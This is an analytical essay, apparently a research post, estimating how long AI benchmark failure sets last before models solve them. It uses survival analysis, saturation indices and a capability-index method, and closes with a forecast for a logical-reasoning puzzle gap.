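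People sometimes get such questions wrong. Individual raters, working without calculators or other tools, answered 90.8% of the starting questions correctly, and the twelve best models scored above 91% on the full exam. Nobody measured how often one person would get 16 answers right in a row, so the strict scores have no human baseline.

Newer models are also failing less. The share of strict failures fell from 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from about 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26% for Claude Fable 5.2. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) contains a smaller example from insurance rules. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 construction scenarios in March 2026 and none in April. This is weak evidence of improvement, since a model with an unchanged error rate of 2 in 58 would still get all 58 right about 13% of the time.

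The results on text-only questions mostly support the view that the remaining errors shrink as models improve. Images are still a broader weakness. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure for text-only families, but 64% to 89% for families with images. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest gap between the two, at eight points.

The newer models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the team wrote the questions itself and keeps about 80% of them private. Developers may still have trained their models on similar picture puzzles, many of which circulate on social media as examples of AI failures. Testing models on the private questions would not reveal this, because they are the same kind of puzzle.

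## How the lifetimes compare and whether they are shrinking

The failure sets covered so far only partly support the view of many AI researchers that benchmarks last less and less time. The table gives lifetimes in months. "≥" marks a censored case, which has only a lower bound, and a dash marks a missing baseline, ceiling estimate or date.

| Set | Release | How the builders chose items | Best score at release | Human baseline reached | 90% reached (85% for ARC-AGI) | Score ceiling reached |
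|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | Adversarial filtering | 59% | 11 | 22 | ≥22 |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | Adversarial filtering | 47% | 41 | 13 | 41 |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | Adversarial filtering | 79% (November 2019 version) | 31 | 20 | 31 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | October 2019 | People wrote items to fool a model | 48% | — | ≥28 | ≥28 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Theory of what AI lacks | 20% (2020 contest) | — | 61 | — |
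| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | Tasks that models had failed | 74% | 0 | 20 | — |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Questions that leading models missed | 9% | — | ≥21 | ≥21 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | February 2025 | Tasks made harder until two models did badly | 45% (harmonic mean) | — | ≥14 | — |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Theory of what AI lacks | 3% | 9 | 13 | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Theory of what AI lacks | 0.5% | 5 (adapter), ≥8 (standard) | 5 (adapter), ≥8 (standard) | — |

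The dates for the first four sets come from fine-tuned models, and the dates for the other six come from general-purpose models. No set has a recorded date under the loss-of-separation rule, mainly because developers stopped publishing scores before the leading models' scores were close together near the top.

The choice of rule can change which test set lasted longer. HellaSwag lasted two and a half years longer than SWAG under the human-baseline rule, but nine months less when the threshold was 90% accuracy. The order reverses because 90% is below the human score on HellaSwag (95.6%) but above the human score on SWAG (88%).

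Age explains little of the variation among the older sets. Models reached the fixed mark on three sets released between May and November 2019, after 13, 20 and 61 months. On SWAG, the oldest set in the table, models reached the human baseline after 11 months, about as quickly as they did on ARC-AGI-2 seven years later.

### Surveys of many benchmarks

The best-known statement that lifetimes have shrunk comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the platform for writing questions against live models. *Dynabench* says that models once took decades to pass human scores on a benchmark, but by 2021 routinely did so within a few years. Its example is GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that saturated within a year, although its makers had thought it was beyond the methods of the time.

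The paper's chart puts every benchmark on one scale:

position = (score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

Each benchmark starts at −1, which is the best model score in its own paper, and reaches 0 when a model matches the human score. On HellaSwag, the starting score was 47.3% and the human score was 95.6%, so RoBERTa's 85.2% sits at about −0.22. A line can therefore look steep because the builders tested weak models or because their human baseline was low.

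In its 2023 update, Contextual AI reported that SuperGLUE, which was meant to last longer than GLUE, had saturated even faster. Scores on later benchmarks rose slightly less steeply, which is some evidence against a steady decline in lifetimes. Contextual AI attributed the change to harder benchmarks and to researchers beginning to test models by prompting instead of fine-tuning. It also reported that BIG-Bench Hard was the one set where models still lagged well behind people. Codex had beaten the average rater on the day that benchmark was released, so the chart probably used the best raters as its baseline.

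Both charts show famous benchmarks, which may not be typical. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so about half lack the history needed to measure a lifetime.

The team sorted 1,079 of the longer score histories by shape. The record score rose steadily in 460, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump in 241. ARC-AGI-1 followed the last pattern, so anyone who had extended its trend line in early 2024 would have expected it to last many more years.

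Ott and colleagues concluded that scores on many benchmarks quickly levelled off, and that this had become more common. But they point out that a record can stop rising because models have reached the ceiling, because methods have stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest. Their method measures progress against the best score on record, so a set that everyone abandoned at 60% looks much like one that models solved at 95%. Their source also held only about a third of all record-setting results, by their own check.

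More recent estimates are shorter but less systematic. In a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the host said that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, was less pessimistic. He pointed to GPQA, a set of science questions from late 2023 that took about two years to saturate, although reasoning models arrived during that time.

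The podcast also describes how a set can lose much of its lifetime before release. Tom Adamczewski, who was building a set of large programming tasks called MirrorCode, said that models had already solved many of the tasks he wrote early in the project. Lifetime is measured from release, so a set that takes a year to build can have a very short measured lifetime even if its questions stayed hard for most of that year.

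Lifetimes probably also depend on the kind of task. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), new tests built the usual way, from text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours, were no longer hard for models by May 2026. Tasks with images were still harder for them. When Epoch staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part, the best models got about 40% right.

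Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows how loosely people use these figures. Its highlights state that models saturate evaluations meant to last for years "in months", but later in the same chapter it puts the useful life of harder tests at "only a few years". The chapter doesn't list the lifetimes behind either figure.

### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues made the most careful attempt to count saturated benchmarks. Their index compares the best score on a leaderboard, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. For a test with *n* questions,

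noise = √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/√*n* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/√*n*]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ noise

index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The noise was 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the noise 9.3, so the index is 0.22.

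Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 reached its threshold of 0.7 for high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those over 60 months old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

The total of 29 depends heavily on the square root of *n* in the formula. If the formula used *n* instead, the index for MATH-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, even though chance could still explain a one-point gap on 500 questions. When the team made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

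The formula also doesn't account for how high the scores are. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the leading models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench's index still falls in the most saturated band.

Even a perfect index, if measured only once, could show only whether a five-year-old test set had been saturated within those five years, not when. Finding the date requires scores from many points in time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses such scores to measure the spread among models from the same period, but it covers only 14 benchmarks.

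At face value, the weak trend with age would support the claim that lifetimes are shrinking. If lifetimes had stayed the same, old sets should be saturated far more often than new ones, because models have had more time to solve them. With a constant average lifetime of four years and the same chance of saturation each month, 22% of one-year-old sets and 83% of seven-year-old sets would be saturated. The observed difference is much smaller, which is consistent with newer sets being saturated faster.

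But the way the team chose benchmarks could also have flattened the trend. The team wanted sets with up-to-date leaderboards and took many of them from reports that developers published between 2022 and 2025. Old sets that models had solved quickly were unlikely to qualify, because developers had stopped using them. SWAG, for instance, is not among the 60.

### Unsolved sets make lifetimes seem to shrink

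Models have had little time to solve the newest test sets, so any that are already solved must have had short lifetimes. The average lifetime of solved sets will therefore be lower for newer sets, even if test sets in general last as long as they used to.

Suppose that lifetimes have always averaged four years and that an unsolved set is equally likely to fall in any month, however old it is. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution. If researchers watch a group of sets for *T* years after release, and the true average lifetime is *m*, the sets solved in that time have an average lifetime of

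*m* − *T* ÷ (e^(*T*/*m*) − 1).

After two years, models have solved 39% of the sets, and those lasted 0.9 years on average. After seven years, they have solved 83%, and those lasted 2.5 years on average. Comparing only the solved sets from 2019 and 2024 in 2026 would therefore suggest that lifetimes had dropped by almost two-thirds, even though they had not changed.

The ten failure sets show the same effect. Under the 90% rule (85% for ARC-AGI), the four solved sets from 2018 and 2019 lasted 29 months on average, and the three solved sets from 2022 or later lasted 13. A fairer estimate also uses the months during which unsolved sets held out:

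average lifetime ≈ total months observed ÷ number of sets solved

This gives 36 months for the older group (144 ÷ 4) and 24 months for the newer group (73 ÷ 3). The remaining difference depends on ARC-AGI-3, which counts as solved only with the adapter. If it is counted as unsolved, as it still is on the standard harness, the newer group's estimate rises to 38 months (76 ÷ 2), slightly above the older group's. With so few solved sets, chance could explain a difference in either direction.

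The evidence that lifetimes are shrinking is stronger if fine-tuned models are excluded. General-purpose models took 46 months to pass 90% on HellaSwag and 61 months to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1. They had not passed 90% on WinoGrande after 56 months, or on Adversarial NLI after 61. The estimated lifetime is 112 months for these older sets and 24 months for the newer ones. The 112-month estimate rests on only two solved sets, but a large fall is plausible because general-purpose models were very weak in 2019 and could not solve any set from that year until they improved.

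The evidence also supports the claim that lifetimes fell from decades to years. If failure sets lasted about 15 years on average, as the handwritten-digit set MNIST did, we would expect about one to be solved in the 217 months of observation behind these estimates. Seven were solved, or six if ARC-AGI-3 is scored with its standard harness. MNIST is only one case and was not a failure set, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less clear whether lifetimes have kept falling since 2018.

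### Items that are hard for only one model

Some of the variation in lifetimes between test sets may come from questions that are hard only for the model they were written to fool. RoBERTa, for example, correctly answered nearly half of the first-round Adversarial NLI questions that had fooled BERT.

Critics argue that adversarially built test sets are unfair to the model used to build them and to closely related models. In filtering experiments by Phang and colleagues, a model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used the same pretrained model.

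Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting questions that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the adversary, the model used to select the questions, even if it makes just as many, because the test contains few questions that would expose the new mistakes. A developer could exploit this by not training on the adversary's training text. Filtering can also remove all the questions that test a skill the adversary has mastered, so the test would not reveal that a new model lacked that skill.

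Kiela and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using two models with different designs as adversaries in a fourth round of Adversarial NLI. They also defended the focus on failures, arguing that a system's performance in the worst cases matters more than its average score on ordinary questions, since people may rely on it in critical settings.

The results from Phang and colleagues only partly support the critics. Filtering with a stronger adversary generally lowered every model's score, so the added difficulty was in large part not specific to the adversary. Some of the changes in the models' ranking may also have been noise, because all the models scored close to chance on the hardest filtered sets, where a few answers can change the order. The researchers thought that using several adversaries together might be fairer, but would take more resources and still favour questions on which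 people disagree.

Later builders did adopt panels of models, and Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examined how this affects the models on the panel. Suppose four models answer each candidate question, and the builders keep it if fewer than half are right. When exactly one of the other three models is right, the question is kept only if model A gets it wrong. A's answers can therefore lower its own score on the finished test but never raise it, as long as the test counts those same answers.

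In practice, the wider effects seem limited. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Li found that the panel's models were still penalized when they answered in another prompt format. When half the panel came from one model family, other models in that family were at a small disadvantage. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a well-known knowledge test, models related to Llama 2 had half the votes, and the changes in ranking were mostly among Llama 2's descendants or among models scoring near chance.

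Difficulty specific to the adversary model therefore mainly makes a test set look harder at release than it is. It can lead to a quick early gain, as on the first round of Adversarial NLI. It cannot explain why the third round stayed hard for years, since XLNet, which had not been an adversary, scored only four points higher than RoBERTa on that round.

### Failures that disappear on a retest

A model that samples its answers may miss a question once and get it right the next time. If test builders keep every question a model missed on one attempt, they will include some it missed by chance, and the same model will score higher on a retest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

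Suppose a model answers 1,000 candidate questions once each. It has a 90% chance of getting each of 800 easy questions right, and a 20% chance on each of 200 hard ones. On average, it misses 80 easy questions and 160 hard ones, and these 240 become the failure set. On a second attempt, it should get 72 of the easy questions right (80 × 0.9) and 32 of the hard ones (160 × 0.2), raising its score on the failure set from 0% to 43%.

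Asking each question twice and keeping only those the model misses both times greatly reduces the problem. That leaves 8 easy questions and 128 hard ones. The model would score 24% on these on a third attempt, mostly from hard questions that it sometimes gets right.

This effect is probably small for most of the sets in the table. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers normally give the same answer every time, so retesting the same copy would change little. BIG-Bench Hard selected whole tasks, each with over a hundred questions, and luck mostly averages out over that many.

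Humanity's Last Exam is more exposed to luck, because the models that screened its questions can give different answers on different attempts. But the best model scored only 9.1% on the finished exam, so luck explains at most about nine points of the later rise to 74.2%. Luck matters more when a newly reported failure rests on one attempt by one model, because a second attempt may succeed.

### Low scores at release

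A low starting score did not reliably mean that a test set would last long. The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at release, and another model passed 85% with the adapter five months later. WinoGrande lasted 31 months, even though its starting score was 79%, only 15 points below its human baseline.

Progress is also uneven within a single set. On HellaSwag, most of the gap between models and humans closed within ten weeks, but the rest took over three years. The last part can take longer because the remaining questions are harder, or because some of them are faulty and the human baseline is close to the highest achievable score.

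Score differences near the top are also hard to measure. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but reliably detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many questions. A small test may therefore appear saturated while models are still improving on it.

### Methods that ended several sets at once

Many of the lifetimes ended after a new method arrived. Pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa solved SWAG and closed most of the gap on HellaSwag within about a year. Ott and colleagues found a slight cluster of unusually large gains across language benchmarks in the same period, 2018 and 2019. Chain-of-thought prompting enabled a model to outscore the average human rater on BIG-Bench Hard in 2022.

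In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham describes three later waves. GPT-4 could do many of the older question-answering and language tasks, then reasoning models saturated some mathematics sets, and then coding agents solved tasks that builders had expected to stay hard. Models solved ARC-AGI-1 in the second wave. Akhtar and colleagues use it in their slides as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end.

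When one model solves several test sets at the same time, the newer sets have shorter lifetimes even if progress has not sped up. For example, if the reasoning model that solved ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 had also solved a set released in late 2023, that set would have lasted one year, compared with five for ARC-AGI-1.

The ten lifetimes are also not independent evidence, because some of them share causes. For example, the short lifetimes of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 may both largely reflect the rapid improvement of reasoning models. If that kind of progress slowed, the next sets could last longer, but another new method could shorten several lifetimes at once.

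### Training aimed at the test

Developers may also shorten a set's life by training on similar questions, as they did with ARC-AGI's public puzzles and the training questions from SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The pressure to do this is probably greater for well-known tests, because a high score on one is good publicity. Stanford HAI mentions accusations that Meta tuned versions of Llama 4 to do well on leaderboards and may have trained it on test data, which the company disputed.

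The broader evidence for this explanation is weak. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of optimising models against the same fixed questions bring the top scores closer together. In their joint analysis, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. But once they controlled for age, neither the number of papers citing a benchmark nor the number of developer reports using it had a significant link with saturation.

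The study also found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public and private test questions. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from secrecy. Keeping questions private also would not stop developers from training on similar ones.

A test set can appear to last longer when developers stop reporting scores on it. HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI came out five months apart, and fine-tuned models started at almost the same score on both. Developers kept reporting HellaSwag scores until it was nearly solved but largely dropped Adversarial NLI, which still has no end date.

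## Using past lifetimes to forecast how long a new gap will last

When a paper reports something AI models can't do, forecasters can estimate how long the failure will last from how long earlier failures lasted. This is called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of similar past cases (the reference class), works out how often or how fast the outcome occurred in that group (the base rate), and only then adjusts for what is unusual about the new case.

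Starting from past cases helps forecasters avoid relying too much on the details of the new one. The HellaSwag paper extended a trend line to reach its estimate of more than 100,000 years, but SWAG's history would have been a better guide.

The main difficulty is choosing the class, because every new gap belongs to several. A failure on logic puzzles reported in 2026 could be grouped with other language failures, with other tests that a computer can generate and mark, or with other gaps found since reasoning models arrived. A wide class supplies more cases, but they resemble the new gap less. For example, the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied are mostly ordinary tests. A narrow class may contain only two or three cases. The ten failure sets compared in the previous section are a compromise between a wide class and a narrow one.

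### The survival estimate

The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical research, estimates survival when some cases are censored. At each age when models solved a set, the method takes the share of the sets still under observation that got past that age, then multiplies the shares together. If models solved *d* of the *n* sets under observation at a given age, the chance of lasting beyond age *t* is

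S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d* ÷ *n*) over all such ages up to *t*.

The table applies this to the ten sets. A set's lifetime ends when a model scores 90% (85% for ARC-AGI), and ARC-AGI-3 counts as solved with the provider adapter.

| Age in months | Sets under observation | Sets solved at that age | Share that got past it | Chance of lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | ARC-AGI-3 | 9/10 | 90% |
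| 13 | 9 | HellaSwag, ARC-AGI-2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 20 | 6 | WinoGrande, BIG-Bench Hard | 4/6 | 47% |
| 22 | 3 | SWAG | 2/3 | 31% |
| 61 | 1 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0/1 | 0% |

A censored test set stays in the calculation until its last known date and is then removed. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is removed after 14 months, Humanity's Last Exam after 21 and Adversarial NLI after 28.

A new gap has an estimated 90% chance of lasting one year, 31% of lasting two and 31% of lasting three. Using only the seven solved sets would lower the two-year figure to 14%. The two-year and three-year figures are equal because no set in the group was solved between 22 and 61 months. Only ARC-AGI-1 remains after month 28, so the three-year figure depends entirely on one unusual test.

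With so few cases, the uncertainty is large. A standard formula for the error is

standard error ≈ S(*t*) × √(sum of *d* ÷ [*n*(*n* − *d*)]).

At two years, the standard error is 0.31 × √(1/90 + 2/63 + 2/24 + 1/6), or about 17 percentage points. A confidence interval calculated to stay between 0% and 100% runs from 6% to 62%. At one year, it runs from 47% to 99%.

Other reasonable choices of sets and rules give different estimates:

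| Reference class and rule | Sets | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, 90% rule | 10 | 90% | 31% | 31% |
| The same, with ARC-AGI-3 unsolved | 10 | 100% | 35% | 35% |
| General-purpose models only, 90% rule | 9 | 89% | 65% | 65% |
| Released in 2022 or later, 90% rule | 5 | 80% | 30% or less | 30% or less |
| Sets with a date for the human baseline | 6 | 33% | 33% | 17% |

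The one-year figure is fairly stable as long as the rule stays the same. It falls to 33% under the human-baseline rule, partly because the human baseline on BIG-Bench Hard was low and partly because long-lived sets such as ARC-AGI-1 are excluded for lack of a dated baseline.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain, because ten cases are too few to show whether gaps really are less likely to be solved in their first year than later. If the risk of being solved were the same every month, seven endings in 217 months of observation would imply a 68% chance of a gap lasting one year, 46% for two and 31% for three.

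### One model can end several sets

The intervals above assume that the ten lifetimes are independent, but some of them share causes. Two of the seven endings came from one model, DeBERTa, which passed 90% on both SWAG and HellaSwag in June 2020.

The same pattern holds across ordinary benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that the best score on each of its 14 benchmarks rose between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible reasons why scores in different subjects are so closely correlated. Companies may work on each subject separately and make sure that every release improves on many of them. Or models may have a general ability that raises all the scores together.

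If progress comes from separate work on each subject, a newly reported weakness that no developer cares about could last a long time. If general ability drives progress, the weakness may disappear without anyone working on it. Epoch has some evidence that general ability drives progress. Models improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has never named, even though developers probably hadn't trained them on it.

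A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much dependence costs. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent cases. With a correlation of only 0.2, ten sets are worth about 3.6. The two-year interval then runs from below 1% to 77%, which rules out very little.

Forecasters also gain less from predicting many gaps at once because the gaps' lifetimes depend on one another. Twenty forecasts made in late 2026 could all be too long if one new training method arrives in 2027.

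### Reasons the base rate could mislead

A weakness described in a little-read preprint could last longer than one exposed by a famous test set, because fewer people try to fix it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of effect in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had reported a score with ten on which none had. Models looked slightly more capable on the first group, but the difference was equal to less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. Reporting a score is a crude sign of effort, but the result suggests that obscurity doesn't make a gap last much longer.

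It is harder to know when an obscure gap has closed. The survival estimate assumes that sets which drop out of testing had the same prospects as those still in use. The chance of lasting two years would be 20% if models had solved all three censored sets just after their last known dates, and 40% if no model ever solves them. At three years, the range is 10% to 40%. The calculation leaves out gaps that nobody retests, and there are probably many of them.

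It is also easier for models to solve a fixed set of questions than to overcome an open-ended weakness. Base rates from fixed sets therefore apply to forecasts of when models will solve the questions in a paper, and a forecast about the underlying weakness should allow more time.

The last problem is that AI may now be improving faster than it was when models solved the older sets. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that its figures for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues also found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled, starting in April 2024, but their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

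If a test set lasts until models gain a certain number of points, doubling their rate of improvement halves its lifetime. Its chance of lasting one year would then equal the old chance of lasting two, or 31%. This estimate is too pessimistic for sets aimed at the strongest current models, since the five released since 2022 have an estimated 80% chance of lasting a year. Their builders kept making the tests harder as models improved. The halved lifetime is a better forecast for a gap that researchers found in older models without trying to defeat the newest ones.

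### Putting models and tests on one scale

Epoch's index offers a rival way to date the end of a test set. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one number per model, and also gives each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

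score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still last very different lengths of time. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI-1, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

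Epoch AI puts the rate of progress at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a rise in score from 20% to 80% would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI-1 and two and a half years on WeirdML. At 6 points a year, each rise would take more than twice as long.

To find when a set will reach 90%, a forecaster can solve the equation for the capability required and divide the remaining distance by the yearly rate *r*:

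years left = (*D* + 2.2 ÷ α − *C*) ÷ *r*,

with *C* now standing for the best current model. The 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9, the ratio of right to wrong answers at 90%.

This method takes into account models' progress on a test set, which a survival curve ignores. A set on which models already score 80% is closer to being solved than one on which they score 5%, even if both came out last month. But the equation requires a slope and a difficulty, which are hardest to estimate for new tests. Ho and colleagues point out that early scores tend to lie on the flat lower part of the equation's curve, which probably makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are and the forecast date too late.

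The equation also assumes that scores can approach 100%. On a set like Humanity's Last Exam, where disputed answers may keep the highest possible score below 90%, it would give a date for a score that models may never reach.

### How accurate the two methods have been

Ho and colleagues fitted their version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Cross-validation, which tests the fit on scores left out of it, implies a typical error of about ten percentage points. This shows that the scale can fill in missing scores, but predicting the scores of future models is harder.

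Researchers tested the forecast by extending the trend as of September 2024 through the following year and comparing it with the actual results. The forecast was slightly too low because every model that set a new record that year was a reasoning model. They had chosen the date as a worst case because it came just before reasoning models changed the trend.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tested a similar approach on 38 models and six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. It repeatedly fitted each method to older models and predicted the scores of the best newer ones. The typical error was 8.2 points when it predicted a general ability score from the release date and then a benchmark score from that. The error was 9.5 points with ratings from the model-comparison site Arena as the middle step, and 12.5 when it predicted the benchmark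 score directly from the date.

How much delay a nine-point error means depends on how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with the index. Suppose the forecast for a given day is 90% and the true score is 81%. If models gain 14 index points a year, they would reach 90% about three months late on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI-1, and about eight months late on a less steep one like WeirdML.

The test set-up can matter more than either error. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, in January 2026 with simple software around the model, and 87% with the best available software. These forecasts differ by 33 points, so one that didn't name the set-up could be off by that much.

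ARC-AGI-1 shows how a change of set-up can make a forecast from the index wrong. By Epoch's current figures for that test, a model needs about 153.7 points for an expected score of 85%. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had 142.7. At 14 points a year, the remaining 11 points would have taken until about October 2025. But the o3 preview passed 85% that same December, with a huge computing budget and after training on the public puzzles. The index was much closer for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, whose 147.1 points imply a score of 59%. ARC Prize measured 60.8%, but this is weak evidence that the index is accurate, because Epoch may have used the same result to fit the curve.

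The survival method can be tested in a similar way. At the end of 2022, a forecaster using the five sets from 2018 and 2019 would have known three lifetimes under the 90% rule and lower bounds for the other two. The forecaster would have given a new set a 100% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting two. Four of the five later sets lasted a year, and ARC-AGI-3 did not if the adapter counts. Of those four, BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI-2 ended within two years, and the other two are too recent to judge at two years. The forecast did reasonably well, but the five outcomes are related and would also fit many other survival curves.

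### The lag between papers and the frontier

Both methods need a starting point, and a paper's headline result is often a poor one. Researchers may take months to run experiments and write them up, while developers release new models. To save money, many studies also use small open models or turn reasoning off.

At the recent pace, a model seven months behind the frontier is about 8 index points behind. If that model scores 50% in a paper, the index equation predicts that the best model on the day of publication would score about 85% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI-1, or 66% on one like WeirdML. Some reported gaps may therefore have closed before the papers were published.

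Switching from no reasoning to full reasoning can matter even more, as BIG-Bench Hard showed in 2022. Before applying a base rate, a forecaster should check which models the researchers tested, how old those models were and how much reasoning they could do.

### First forecast: people standing in a line

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026) shows why this check matters. It gives models puzzles about people standing in a line. A puzzle might state, in random order, that Ana is in front of Ben and Ben is in front of Carla. The model has to say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The puzzles have between 4 and 1,024 names, and guessing scores 50%.

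Each puzzle comes in two versions with the same answer. The second reverses some comparisons, so that "Ana is in front of Ben" becomes "Ben is behind Ana", and reshuffles the list. Jiang and Zhai argue that a model has mastered the task only if it gets both versions right at every length.

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% and GPT-5 scored 76.0% on the original puzzles with 1,024 names. GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 56.8% of the pairs it gave readable answers to. The paper concludes that even strong models fail.

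But GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, which in practice meant no reasoning at all. The paper also tested the newer GPT-5.4 at four settings:

| Reasoning effort | 4–1,024 names, original | 4–1,024 names, reworded | 2,048 names, original | 2,048 names, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
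| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

GPT-5.4, which was available by March 2026, solves nearly all puzzles with up to 1,024 names at medium or high effort, so the gap on these puzzles didn't exist at the frontier when the paper came out. Under the 90% rule, this part of the test had a lifetime of zero, and we don't need a base rate to estimate it.

The remaining gap is on the reworded version with 2,048 names, where GPT-5.4 scored 65% at high effort. Length alone can't explain most of that failure, because the same model scored 94% on the original version. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they reworded the longest puzzles. In the shorter ones, the reversed comparisons all came from one end of the line. With 2,048 names, they used a coin toss to decide whether to reverse each comparison, so the two forms were mixed throughout. On shorter puzzles, mixing the forms lowered GPT-5.4's score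 from 82.6% to 74.9% when it didn't reason. The paper doesn't report the effect of mixing at high effort.

The puzzle also has a shortcut. A person at either end of the line appears in only one comparison, and that comparison shows which end. A model could therefore answer by finding one comparison in a long list, and a model allowed to run code could probably solve any of these puzzles with a short program.

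This forecast counts the gap as closed when a general-purpose model without tools scores at least 90% on both versions with 2,048 names. Based on the base rate for the ten sets, the gap has a 90% chance of lasting until October 2027 and a 31% chance of lasting until October 2028.

Several facts suggest that this gap will close much sooner. GPT-5.4 was about seven months old by October, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody filtered the puzzles to keep only those that the newest models failed. A computer can also generate and mark unlimited practice puzzles. When Jiang and Zhai trained a small Qwen model on similar puzzles with other relation words, its score on the original front-and-behind puzzles rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, although it still did badly on long lines.

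The index method also gives an earlier date. On a yes-or-no test, a score of 65% is 30% of the way from guessing to perfect, and 90% is 80% of the way. Moving from 30% to 80% on that scale takes about 11 index points at ARC-AGI-1's slope and 28 at WeirdML's. If models gain 14 points a year from March 2026, they would reach a score of 90% between December 2026 and March 2028. The true slope is unknown, so the date could fall outside this range.

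One way to combine this evidence is to split the forecast into two judgments. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the gap was still open at the frontier in October 2026. If it was, suppose it has a 31% chance of lasting another year, which is the base rate with the clock running twice as fast. The chance that it is still open in October 2027 is then

0.60 × 0.31 ≈ 19%.

More cautious inputs of 80% and 50% give 40%, and inputs of 40% and 25% give 10%. All three estimates are far below the unadjusted 90%, mainly because the paper didn't test the newest models.

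The broader weakness should last much longer. Jiang and Zhai's standard covers lines of any length, so someone can always double the number of names until the list is too long for a model to read. Because some length will defeat any model without tools, it makes sense to forecast an end date only for the fixed version.

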